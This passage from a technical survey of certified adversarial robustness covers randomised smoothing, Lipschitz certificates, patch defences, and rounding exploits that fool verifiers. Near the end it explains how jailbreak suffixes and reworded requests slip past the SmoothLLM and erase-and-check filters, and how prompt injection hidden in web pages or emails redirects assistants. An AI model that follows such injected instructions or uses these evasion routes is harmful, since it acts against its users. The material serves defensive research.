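Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters and added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32, but only to 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128. At a fixed size of a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

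The smaller networks were therefore too small for this task, so underfitting is a problem on large datasets. The experiments stop at a billion parameters, so they do not show how far the gains will continue. On all of ImageNet, the next doubling added only 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at radius 36/255.

They also don't isolate how much accuracy is lost because of the bound. That would require a comparison with an unconstrained network of the same size, trained on the same images to be equally robust. LipNeXt's best clean accuracy on ImageNet is 57.0%, 34 points below the 91.0% that *VanillaBench* lists for the best ordinary model, but that model was trained on billions of extra images and did not need large margins.

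## Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can provide certificates for a classifier of any size and architecture, whereas Lipschitz networks need specially designed layers. It runs the classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. The certificates apply to this new majority-vote classifier, not to the original. Like most Lipschitz certificates, they cover ℓ2 changes, but each has a small probability of being wrong.

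### The smoothed classifier

Call the original classifier f the base classifier. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the highest P[ f(x + noise) = c ],

where the noise in each input value is independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had already used this idea to train the first certified ImageNet classifier, but their method certified smaller radii than it could have. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the votes can justify. If the most likely class has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, then g gives the same answer for every ℓ2 change smaller than

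R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) ],

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. In the worst case all the other votes go to a single rival, so q = 1 − p and the radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The theorem holds for any f, but it requires Gaussian noise with the same σ for every input and either the true probabilities or safe bounds on them.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

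Suppose σ = 0.5 and f answers "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies of an image x. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ. The guarantee must hold for every base classifier that gives "cat" 90% of the votes at x, so the proof is based on the one for which that share falls fastest under the shift.

The most damaging classifier gives its 10% of other answers at the points whose likelihood rises by the largest factor when the cloud moves. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, this factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The classifier's "cat" region is therefore a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and the rival class on the other side.

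The rest of the calculation has only one dimension. The boundary must be Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 standard deviations from x, which is a distance of 0.64. After a shift of length r, the share of votes for "cat" is

Φ(1.28 − r/σ).

A shift of 0.5 lowers the vote share for "cat" to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Every smaller change leaves "cat" with a majority, whatever f is. Since f might be this half-space classifier, nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. For most neural networks the true radius is probably larger.

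The theorem can also be proved using Lipschitz constants. Averaging over the noise limits the change in Φ⁻¹(p) to at most 1/σ per unit of distance between images. Smoothing therefore gives any classifier a known Lipschitz bound without constraining its layers.

### Counting votes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
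2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true share, with a probability of at most 0.001 that the bound is too high.
4. If the bound is ½ or less, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate with a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(bound).

With σ = 0.5, about 90,300 votes out of 100,000 for the top class give a lower bound of 0.9 on its probability and a certified radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The same share of 1,000 votes gives a bound of about 0.87 and a radius of 0.56.

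The number of votes also sets a ceiling on the radius. Suppose all n votes agree. A class with a true share below 0.001^(1/n) would win n votes in a row with a probability of less than 0.001, so this number is the lower bound. For 100,000 votes it is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.91. Even if f answered "cat" for every possible input, and so had an infinite true radius, the procedure could not certify more. These are the ceilings for σ = 0.5:

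| Unanimous votes | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest certified radius | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 2.17 |

Lowering the failure probability requires far fewer extra votes than increasing the radius. Going from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify by only 5%, to 1.82. With a failure probability of one in a thousand, certifying a million images could produce up to a thousand false certificates on average.

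The procedure also uses a loose upper bound on the runner-up's share of the votes, because it counts every vote that did not go to the top class. If the top class has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 5%, the full theorem gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, but the procedure abstains because its bound for the runner-up is 55%.

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting its class without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds, because 100 votes are often enough. The classifier abstains when the vote is too close to call, which happened on 12% of images with 100 votes and 1% with 10,000. The certificate guarantees that no other class has a majority within the radius, but an attacker can still make abstentions more common by moving an image almost that far, where the top class may have barely half of the votes.

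Brau and colleagues name the computing cost and the merely probabilistic guarantee as the two drawbacks that most hinder the use of smoothing.

### Choosing the noise level

The ceiling on the radius is proportional to σ, so larger radii need more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives these ImageNet results for the networks of Cohen and colleagues:

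| σ | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.0 | Certified, 1.5 | Certified, 2.0 | Certified, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros occur because σ and the number of votes limit the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 votes, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.95, however reliable the base classifier is. Raising σ to 1 makes a radius of 3 possible but lowers accuracy at radius 0 by 23 points.

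The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the radius of 0.64 in the example above. The noise can still have a mild effect on the classifier because random noise mostly cancels out, as in the earlier linear example.

### Training on noise and on attacks

Ordinary classifiers are not trained on images as noisy as those used in randomised smoothing, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with the same noise that they used for certification. In one comparison at σ = 0.5, smoothing certified 0.4% of ImageNet images at radius 0 with a network trained on clean images, and 56.5% with one trained on noisy images.

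Hadi Salman and colleagues added adversarial training to randomised smoothing. Their attack searches for a change to the image that fools the smoothed classifier, not just a single run of the base classifier f, and f then trains on noisy copies of the attacked image. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5, and from 12% to 20% at a radius of 3.

Both methods require training a special classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an existing classifier. The certificate still holds because the theorem allows any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. However, certified accuracy was only 33% at a radius of 0.5.

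### Denoising with a diffusion model

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, which is already trained to remove noise of many strengths. The method finds the step of the diffusion process whose noise matches σ, rescales the noisy image to suit that step, and runs the model once to estimate the clean image. An ordinary classifier then labels the estimate. For ImageNet they used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, without retraining either.

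Carlini and colleagues compare published ImageNet results, taking the best of several noise levels at each radius. Clean accuracy is for the model used at radius 0.5, and dashes mark missing results.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.5 | Certified, 2.0 | Certified, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 33.0% | 16.0% | – | – | – |
| Training on noise | 67.0% | 49.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
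| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 65.0% | 56.0% | 37.0% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| DRT, an ensemble | 52.2% | 46.8% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Custom denoiser | 60.0% | 33.0% | 6.0% | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser | 82.8% | 71.1% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Diffusion denoising greatly improved both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at small radii. At a radius of 1, its certified accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt of Hu and colleagues, which certifies without randomness, though that network was trained without outside images.

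The diffusion denoiser was ten points behind the best earlier method at a radius of 3. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when an image is very noisy, the model generates details that belong to another class. This would also explain why denoising in one step worked better than the usual gradual process, which adds fresh noise at each step. The gradual process produced sharper images, but sometimes of the wrong class. A sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than a single step on CIFAR-10, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy.

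Part of the improvement comes from extra data, since the classifiers were pretrained on larger image collections. Carlini and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone. It certified 55.7% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 63.0% for the pretrained one. Fine-tuning it on denoised images raised this to 63.8%, above the 60.4% of the best earlier method without extra data. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helps. At σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier recognised 72.3% of images cleaned by a standard diffusion model, but only 60.1% of those cleaned by a model trained on that noise level alone.

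### Improvements since 2024

The denoiser's output is not quite an ordinary image. If the model estimates the noise imperfectly, the classifier receives

x + σ × (true noise − estimated noise),

with both noises scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that makes this error especially damaging, and train the classifier on the results. They report new best results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) also adapts the classifier to denoised images, but uses one with only 87 million parameters and adjusts about 1% of them.

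Running a large diffusion model thousands of times is slow. DensePure, which uses several denoising steps and votes, can take 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) replaces both the denoiser and the classifier with a single network. During pretraining, the network learns to give similar internal features to versions of the same image with slightly different amounts of noise, and different features to other images. It then learns the class labels. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was on average 5.3% higher than with the method of Carlini and colleagues, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii, with one eighty-fifth of the computation.

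All three methods change only the base classifier, so the theorem applies to them without modification.

### A different noise level for each image

Some images tolerate much more noise than others, so a single σ suits few of them well. But if σ depended freely on the image, an attacker could perturb the image so that the classifier used a different σ, and the theorem would no longer apply.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this with two smoothed classifiers. The first chooses σ from a short list and is certified to make the same choice within some radius. The second classifies the image with the chosen σ. If the choice of σ is certified up to 0.9 and the class up to 1.2, the final radius is 0.9, the smaller of the two. The failure probabilities add up, so allowing 0.0005 for each step keeps the total at 0.001. The guarantee is as rigorous as the original, and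 Sun and colleagues have formalised their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

The gain in accuracy is less clear. These are their ImageNet results with diffusion denoising:

| Noise | Radius 0 | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.0 | Certified, 1.5 | Certified, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| σ = 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
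| Chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

At every radius, one of the two fixed values of σ does better than choosing σ for each image. But choosing it for each image lets a single classifier work reasonably well across the whole range of radii, with about 60% more computation. This method also certified 2.8 to 7.0 points more than the best earlier method of its kind at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but 8.2 points less at a radius of 2.

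### Using fewer votes

Checking a radius chosen in advance takes far fewer votes than finding the largest one that can be certified. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires a true vote share above Φ(1) = 84.1%, which 40 unanimous votes are enough to establish with a failure probability of 0.001.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes a procedure that starts with a small batch of votes and continues with larger ones only if the result is still unclear. Each check is another chance to certify a wrong result, so stopping as soon as the votes look good enough would invalidate the guarantee. The procedure corrects for this by dividing the allowed failure probability among the planned checks. With ten checks, each may fail with a probability of 0.0001, and the number of unanimous votes required rises from 40 to 54.

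*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence sequences, bounds that remain valid however often one checks them. Depending on the radius, this method needed an average of 531 to 2,169 votes per image, compared with 1,976 to 4,623 for the earlier procedure. Both give a rigorous guarantee.

### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the base classifier once on the clean image instead of many times on noisy copies. They use the classifier's derivatives to estimate how noise would spread its class scores, assuming that the network's features respond linearly. They convert this spread into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, then draw 100,000 lists from it and count how often each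 class has the highest probability. Drawing these lists takes little compute, so certifying an ImageNet image took 10.8 seconds, compared with 123.5 for ordinary smoothing. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, one network ran 494 times faster.

Lin and colleagues state that the method preserves formal guarantees, but their confidence bound covers random error in the draws from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real votes. One of their theorems limits part of this difference when the class scores vary little, but the limit contains an unspecified constant and they do not include it in the radius. The linear approximation also assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube of possible images.

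Their own results show how large the error can be. The table compares the two methods on networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5:

| | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 0 | ImageNet, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 85.4% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 46.5% |

A radius of 1 requires at least 97.7% of the noisy copies to receive the correct class. Laplace-bridged smoothing reports that radius for three-quarters of the CIFAR-10 images, but ordinary smoothing, which counted actual votes, could confirm a majority for only 8.4%. Most of the reported radii therefore cannot be valid certificates for the smoothed classifier. They might describe some other classifier, but the smoothing theorem would not apply to it.

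Lin and colleagues point out that Accelerated Smoothing, a 2024 method that trains a second network to predict the vote counts, also lacks a formal guarantee.

### The limit for ℓ∞ changes

An ℓ2 certificate also covers some ℓ∞ changes, but this protection weakens as the number of input values d grows. Changing every value by ε produces an ℓ2 change of length ε√d, so a radius of R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to

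R / √d.

The ceiling of 1.91 for σ = 0.5 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 8.8/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 1.3/255 on ImageNet. To cover RobustBench's ImageNet limit of 4/255, the ℓ2 radius would have to be 6.1, which would take about 12 billion unanimous votes even with σ = 1. Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian smoothing cannot certify a radius larger than R from the vote shares alone, because for every direction there is a base classifier with the same shares whose smoothed version fails just beyond R.

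They hoped that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. A simple base classifier shows why this is difficult for ℓ∞. Suppose it adds up all the input values and compares the total with a threshold, and the noise in each value is independent with standard deviation s. The noise moves the total by about s√d, while an attacker who raises every value by ε moves it by εd. If 90% of the votes agree and d is large, the threshold is about 1.28 × s√d away, and the attacker can reach it with

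ε = 1.28 × s / √d.

Any certificate that holds for every base classifier must therefore stay below this value. The same calculation for a general ℓp norm gives 1.28 × s × d^(1/p − 1/2), which shrinks with dimension when p is greater than 2. The calculation assumes independent noise with a finite standard deviation. In 2020 Avrim Blum and colleagues proved a similar limit without assuming independence. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier requires the noise in almost every pixel to grow in proportion to ε√d, and eventually the noise hides the image.

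However, more noise is not always harmful. If a 224 × 224 picture shows the same thing as a 56 × 56 one, averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels divides the noise by four, so the larger picture can tolerate four times the σ. Its ℓ2 radius and √d are then both four times as large, so their ratio, the ℓ∞ radius, is unchanged. The limit is a problem only when the additional pixels carry details that the classifier needs.

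Another way round the limit is to use more information than the vote shares. The theorems have to allow for classifiers that add up every pixel, but a second vote under a different kind of noise can rule some of these out. Linyi Li and colleagues proposed such a method in 2022 and proved that its ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d if the base classifier gives the same answer almost everywhere in a large region around the image. That growth would stop the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking.

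### Uneven losses between classes

Smoothing can also reduce accuracy much more for some classes than for others. Suppose one class fills a ball of radius 10 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, another class surrounds it, and the base classifier is always right. Noise with σ = 0.25 almost always has a length close to 13.9, so almost every noisy copy of an image lands outside the ball, even if the image is at the centre. The smoothed classifier therefore never predicts the inner class. Smoothing reduces accuracy from 100% to zero for that class and leaves it at 100% for the other.

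Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues proved in 2021 that enclosed or narrow class regions shrink as σ grows if the base classifier stays the same. Training on noisy images can help, because the base classifier can learn to assign the area around an enclosed region to that region's class. But they showed that such training does not always remove the imbalance between classes.

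## What a certificate guarantees in use

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer is the same everywhere within a given radius of an input. Researchers who measure certified accuracy also know the input's correct label and that nobody has altered the input. The operator of a deployed model usually knows neither, so they can't tell whether the certified answer is correct or whether an attacker has already altered the input.

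### Stability and correctness

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the problem with a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same class a probability of 0.75 for every image. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify all its answers at a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.34. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy and certified accuracy would both be 10%, which would expose it in a test with known labels. In use, however, its certificates would look like those of a good classifier.

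Adversarial examples can have certificates too. Suppose a picture of a cat lies 0.1 from the boundary between "cat" and "dog", and an attacker moves it 0.5 straight across it. The altered picture is 0.4 inside the "dog" region, so a perfect certifier gives the answer "dog" a certified radius of 0.4. This certificate is valid because no smaller change would turn the answer back into "cat".

An operator who knew the attacker's limit, ε, could still catch the attack by rejecting any answer with a certified radius below ε, much as the Lipschitz-margin detector described earlier does. The original is within ε of the altered version, so a certificate of radius ε would show that both get the same answer and the attack had failed. In the example, an operator who knew that the limit was 0.5 would reject the "dog" answer, because its radius is only 0.4.

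### Whether certificates provide security

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, state this argument as a theorem: if a model answers only when it can certify the answer at ε, no input it answers is an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues have a seemingly contradictory theorem that a certificate gives no information about whether an input has been attacked.

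Both theorems are correct, because they rest on different assumptions. Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker stays within ε, and they call an input adversarial only if the change altered the model's answer, so a picture that the model already misclassified does not count. Cullen and colleagues assume no limit. They accept that an attacker who stays within ε cannot change an answer certified at ε, but point out that the answer could still be wrong. In practice, the two groups differ over whether an operator can know the limit and whether users will understand how much the guarantee depends on it.

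Mangal and colleagues regard resistance to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. They concede that real attackers need not respect such a limit, and that many cannot change every pixel as the threat model allows. But a proof needs a precise definition of a small change, and they doubt anyone can define similarity of meaning precisely enough. If a second neural network judged whether two images were similar, an attacker could try to fool both networks at once.

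Proponents of certificates argue mainly that proofs end the cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others break it. A valid proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. They also argue that accuracy, robustness and easy certification need not conflict if the classes are far enough apart, since a suitable function with a small Lipschitz constant then exists.

Cullen and colleagues worry that if a certificate is sold as a security guarantee, users may neglect other protections, and the result would be "security theater". They think the only reliable information an operator can act on is the absence of a certificate. Certificates may also help attackers, who learn that no change within the radius will work and can search farther away. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, but this would not stop a white-box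 attacker, who can usually compute them independently.

Cullen and colleagues also answer two objections to their position. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They reply that a false sense of security can do more harm than the protection prevents. The second is that certification is still a research topic for experts, who understand its limits. They reply that people without that expertise will eventually rely on these systems and may overestimate them.

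The evidence supports parts of both positions. Attackers have repeatedly broken defences that lacked proofs, while certificates have failed because of software bugs, rounding errors and incomplete proofs. But the attackers of the phishing detector described earlier cropped and blurred images, and certificates limited to changes of small norm do not cover such edits. The claim about accuracy is so far only that accurate and robust functions exist, since certified training still lowers clean accuracy considerably.

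Rejecting uncertified answers also discards some correct ones. With the best LipNeXt for CIFAR-10, requiring a certificate at 36/255 would discard correct answers for 11% of all images. An attacker could deliberately increase the number of rejections, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge.

### Changes outside the norm limit

Many harmless changes to a photograph are large when measured by a norm. If the left half of a 32 × 32 colour image is black and the right half is white, moving the edge one pixel to the left changes 96 colour values from 0 to 1, which is an ℓ2 change of √96 ≈ 9.8. Brightening an image by a tenth of the full range is an ℓ2 change of about 5.5. Both are much larger than 0.42, the largest radius in the usual CIFAR-10 tables for Lipschitz networks.

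A certificate in one norm may also not cover changes that are tiny in another. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers changing every value by 8/255 at once, a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. It does not cover changing a single value by 9/255, although that change has an ℓ2 length of only 0.035.

Mangal and colleagues describe a way to certify some larger changes by limiting the parameters of the transformation instead of the pixels. A rotation has one parameter, its angle, and a uniform change in brightness also has one. A verifier can divide the permitted range of angles into short intervals, calculate the range of values each pixel takes within each interval, and propagate those ranges through the network.

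The linear classifier from the first section shows how much this can help. Suppose half of its 3,072 weights are +0.01 and the other half are −0.01. If an attacker can change each value independently by 0.1, the score can move by 3.07. If the attacker can only brighten the whole image by 0.1, the effects of the positive and negative weights cancel and the score does not move, provided no value reaches the top of its range. The certificate then covers changes in brightness, but not a rotation or a shadow across half the picture.

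Changes such as different weather have no simple formula, so Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, learns models of natural variation from data. A proof based on a learned model covers only the variations that the model can produce, which may differ from what a camera will record.

### A certified defence against patches

In a patch attack, someone changes only a small region of the image, but as much as they like, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against this by covering parts of the image. It works with any classifier and needs only an upper limit on the size of the patch.

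For a patch of 32 × 32 pixels on a 224 × 224 image, about 2% of its area, the method uses 36 square masks in a 6 × 6 grid. Each mask is 64 pixels wide and starts at most 33 pixels from the next, so at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The defence then works as follows:

1. It classifies the image 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
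2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If the answer never changes, it returns that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

To certify a clean, labelled image, a program checks that the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. There are 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself.

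The proof considers a mask M that covers the patch. With M applied, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the classifier's answer is correct, and it remains correct under any second mask. The answers in step 1 therefore cannot all be wrong. A wrong minority answer cannot pass step 2, because adding M as the second mask makes the answer correct. If the correct answer is in the minority, the answer under M passes step 2, so the defence reaches step 3 only when the majority is right.

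With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. The best earlier certified defence in the comparison reached 54.6%. These are the certified accuracies for different attackers, with the last two rows based on 500 images:

| Permitted patch | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
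| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, 8% | 46.1% |
| One square, 25% | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |

The loss of clean accuracy is under one percentage point, far less than the loss from certified training against ℓ∞ changes. Photographs usually contain enough evidence for a classifier to recognise an object when part of the image is hidden. The attacker also has to leave most of the image untouched, whereas an ℓ∞ attacker can slightly alter every pixel. The method's main drawback is its computation time of 0.67 seconds per image. A faster setting with fewer masks takes 0.08 seconds but certifies only 44.3% of images against a 2% patch.

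Traffic signs lack this redundancy. Saxena, Verma and colleagues reported in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (November 2026) that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German traffic signs with normally trained classifiers. A mask over the centre of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look alike. With one of the classifiers, the defence certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test.

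They then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the same masks. For the better network, certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, and clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The proof still holds because it applies to any classifier. The test used 2,000 images and digital patches, so it does not show how well the defence works against a printed sticker photographed at an angle.

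*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% patch, but this is not an established lower bound on robust accuracy. The defence runs the classifier under a single round of masks that covers every possible patch position six times. When the classifier's answers disagree, the defence returns a class that appears exactly six times, or the majority answer if there is no such class. The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote gives the correct label. If the classifier is correct under the six masks that cover the patch and also under one that misses it, the correct class has seven votes, and a wrong majority could win.

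### Inputs that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate starts from a clean image with a known label. Xiang and colleagues use it to estimate how often the defence will be right, and do not aim to guarantee the answer for an individual image in use. An operator could run the same check on each incoming image, using the classifier's own answer in place of the true label. But Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this check can never certify a successfully attacked version of a certified image. The mask that covers the patch restores the correct answer, which differs from the classifier's answer to the unmasked image, so the check fails.

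MRCert uses different procedures for images that appear clean and images that appear patched. If some pair of masks changes the answer, it searches for one mask after which no two further masks change the answer. It certifies that answer if three further masks don't change it either. The certificate covers every image that differs from the input by one patch, including the clean original, so the original must receive the same answer.

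On ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide, MRCert reached 35.1% certified accuracy on attacked images, while an earlier masking method certified none. Certifying attacked images partly meets the objection of Cullen and colleagues, because an operator can certify an answer without knowing whether the input has been altered. The guarantee still depends on every input being either clean or one patch away from a clean image.

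### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. The common 32-bit format stores about seven significant digits, so near one million it can represent only multiples of 0.0625. If a network adds 1,000,000 to a margin of 0.03 and then subtracts 1,000,000, the result is 0. With real numbers, the result would still be 0.03, so such a proof would not reveal the error.

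Murray (2026) tested whether floating-point arithmetic causes false certificates in a Lipschitz certifier whose software had been proved correct for real arithmetic (*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*). For three ordinary image networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around the test images found none at the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3.

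The result changed when Murray altered the weights of a network for handwritten digits, adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the next layer. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 370 false certificates for a CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of the total. These figures are minimums because the search could have missed others.

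To account for rounding, Murray requires a larger margin. The certifier calculates how much rounding could change the scores for any input within the radius, and certifies an answer only if the margin covers both this change and the effect of the attack. For the digits, certified accuracy fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. For CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% when Murray first measured the network's rounding errors in higher precision. With 64-bit arithmetic, certified accuracy did not fall. With 16-bit arithmetic, which reduces the computing resources needed to run large networks, the method could not certify anything.

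Rounding can also affect the certifier's calculation. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes an adversarial example inside the certified radius of an unaltered test image. It recommends interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower limit for every number.

A harder problem is that the same network can give different results on different machines. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A malicious designer can use such a calculation as a hidden switch that depends on the order of operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of operations in this way, and misled every verifier they tested. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic. Rounding is probably a minor concern for a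 network that an operator trained and runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, but it is a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier.

### What counts as a small change to text

An image's brightness can be changed slightly, but replacing a word always swaps one vocabulary item for another. Certificates for text usually count edits, such as words that an attacker replaces, inserts or deletes. Counting edits makes a proof possible, but the number of edits has little to do with how much the meaning changes. A limit of one edit already allows an attacker to add "not" to a film review, which can reverse the correct label. A limit of ten excludes most paraphrases, although even a complete rewording can leave the label unchanged.

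Randomised smoothing can work with such edits if it deletes words at random instead of adding noise. Suppose it deletes each word with probability 0.9, classifies what remains, and repeats this many times. If an attacker has replaced r words, all of them disappear in a share 0.9^r of the copies. Those copies look exactly as they would have without the attack, so the winning class's share of the votes, p, can fall by at most 1 − 0.9^r. The answer is safe if

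p − (1 − 0.9^r) > ½.

Even with p = 1, this holds only up to r = 6. Proving it for six words with a failure probability of 0.001 takes at least 217 runs of the classifier, all of which must agree. Deleting 99% of the words raises the largest possible r to 68 but leaves about two words of a 200-word review. As with images, a larger radius requires hiding more of the input that the classifier needs.

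This method suits classifiers that choose from a few labels. A chatbot can phrase the same answer in many ways, so a vote has to compare something other than exact wording, such as whether each response is harmful. SmoothLLM, a defence in Robey's thesis, runs a chatbot on randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote on whether the attack has succeeded. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working when a few of its characters change. That is plausible for gibberish strings optimised by an algorithm, but an attacker can also write a persuasive request that still works despite a few typing errors.

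### Checking a prompt with parts removed

A filter for harmful prompts can be certified without a vote. A method called erase-and-check removes tokens (words or pieces of words) from the prompt, runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request that the filter recognises and appends up to 20 tokens to disguise it. Removing 0 to 20 tokens from the end gives 21 versions, one of which is exactly the original request, so the filter catches it.

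The number of filter runs needed depends on where the attacker can insert text. For a 100-token prompt, checking for a single block of up to 20 tokens at any position takes 1,811 runs, while checking for just three tokens that can be placed separately takes 166,751.

The guarantee covers only added text, not a request that the attacker has reworded or one that the filter would have missed without any disguise. Checking many versions of a prompt also makes false alarms more likely, because a harmless prompt has to pass every check. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of versions independently, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. In practice, errors on similar versions would overlap, so the rate would be lower, but it cannot fall below the filter's original false alarm rate.

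### Rules for the surrounding system

Some guarantees limit what a model's output can cause, so they hold even if an attack on the model succeeds. They matter most for assistants that read untrusted text and can also send messages or change files. Someone can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and the assistant may follow them as if they came from its user. This attack, called prompt injection, has no natural size limit, so a certificate that covers up to six edited words is of little use against it.

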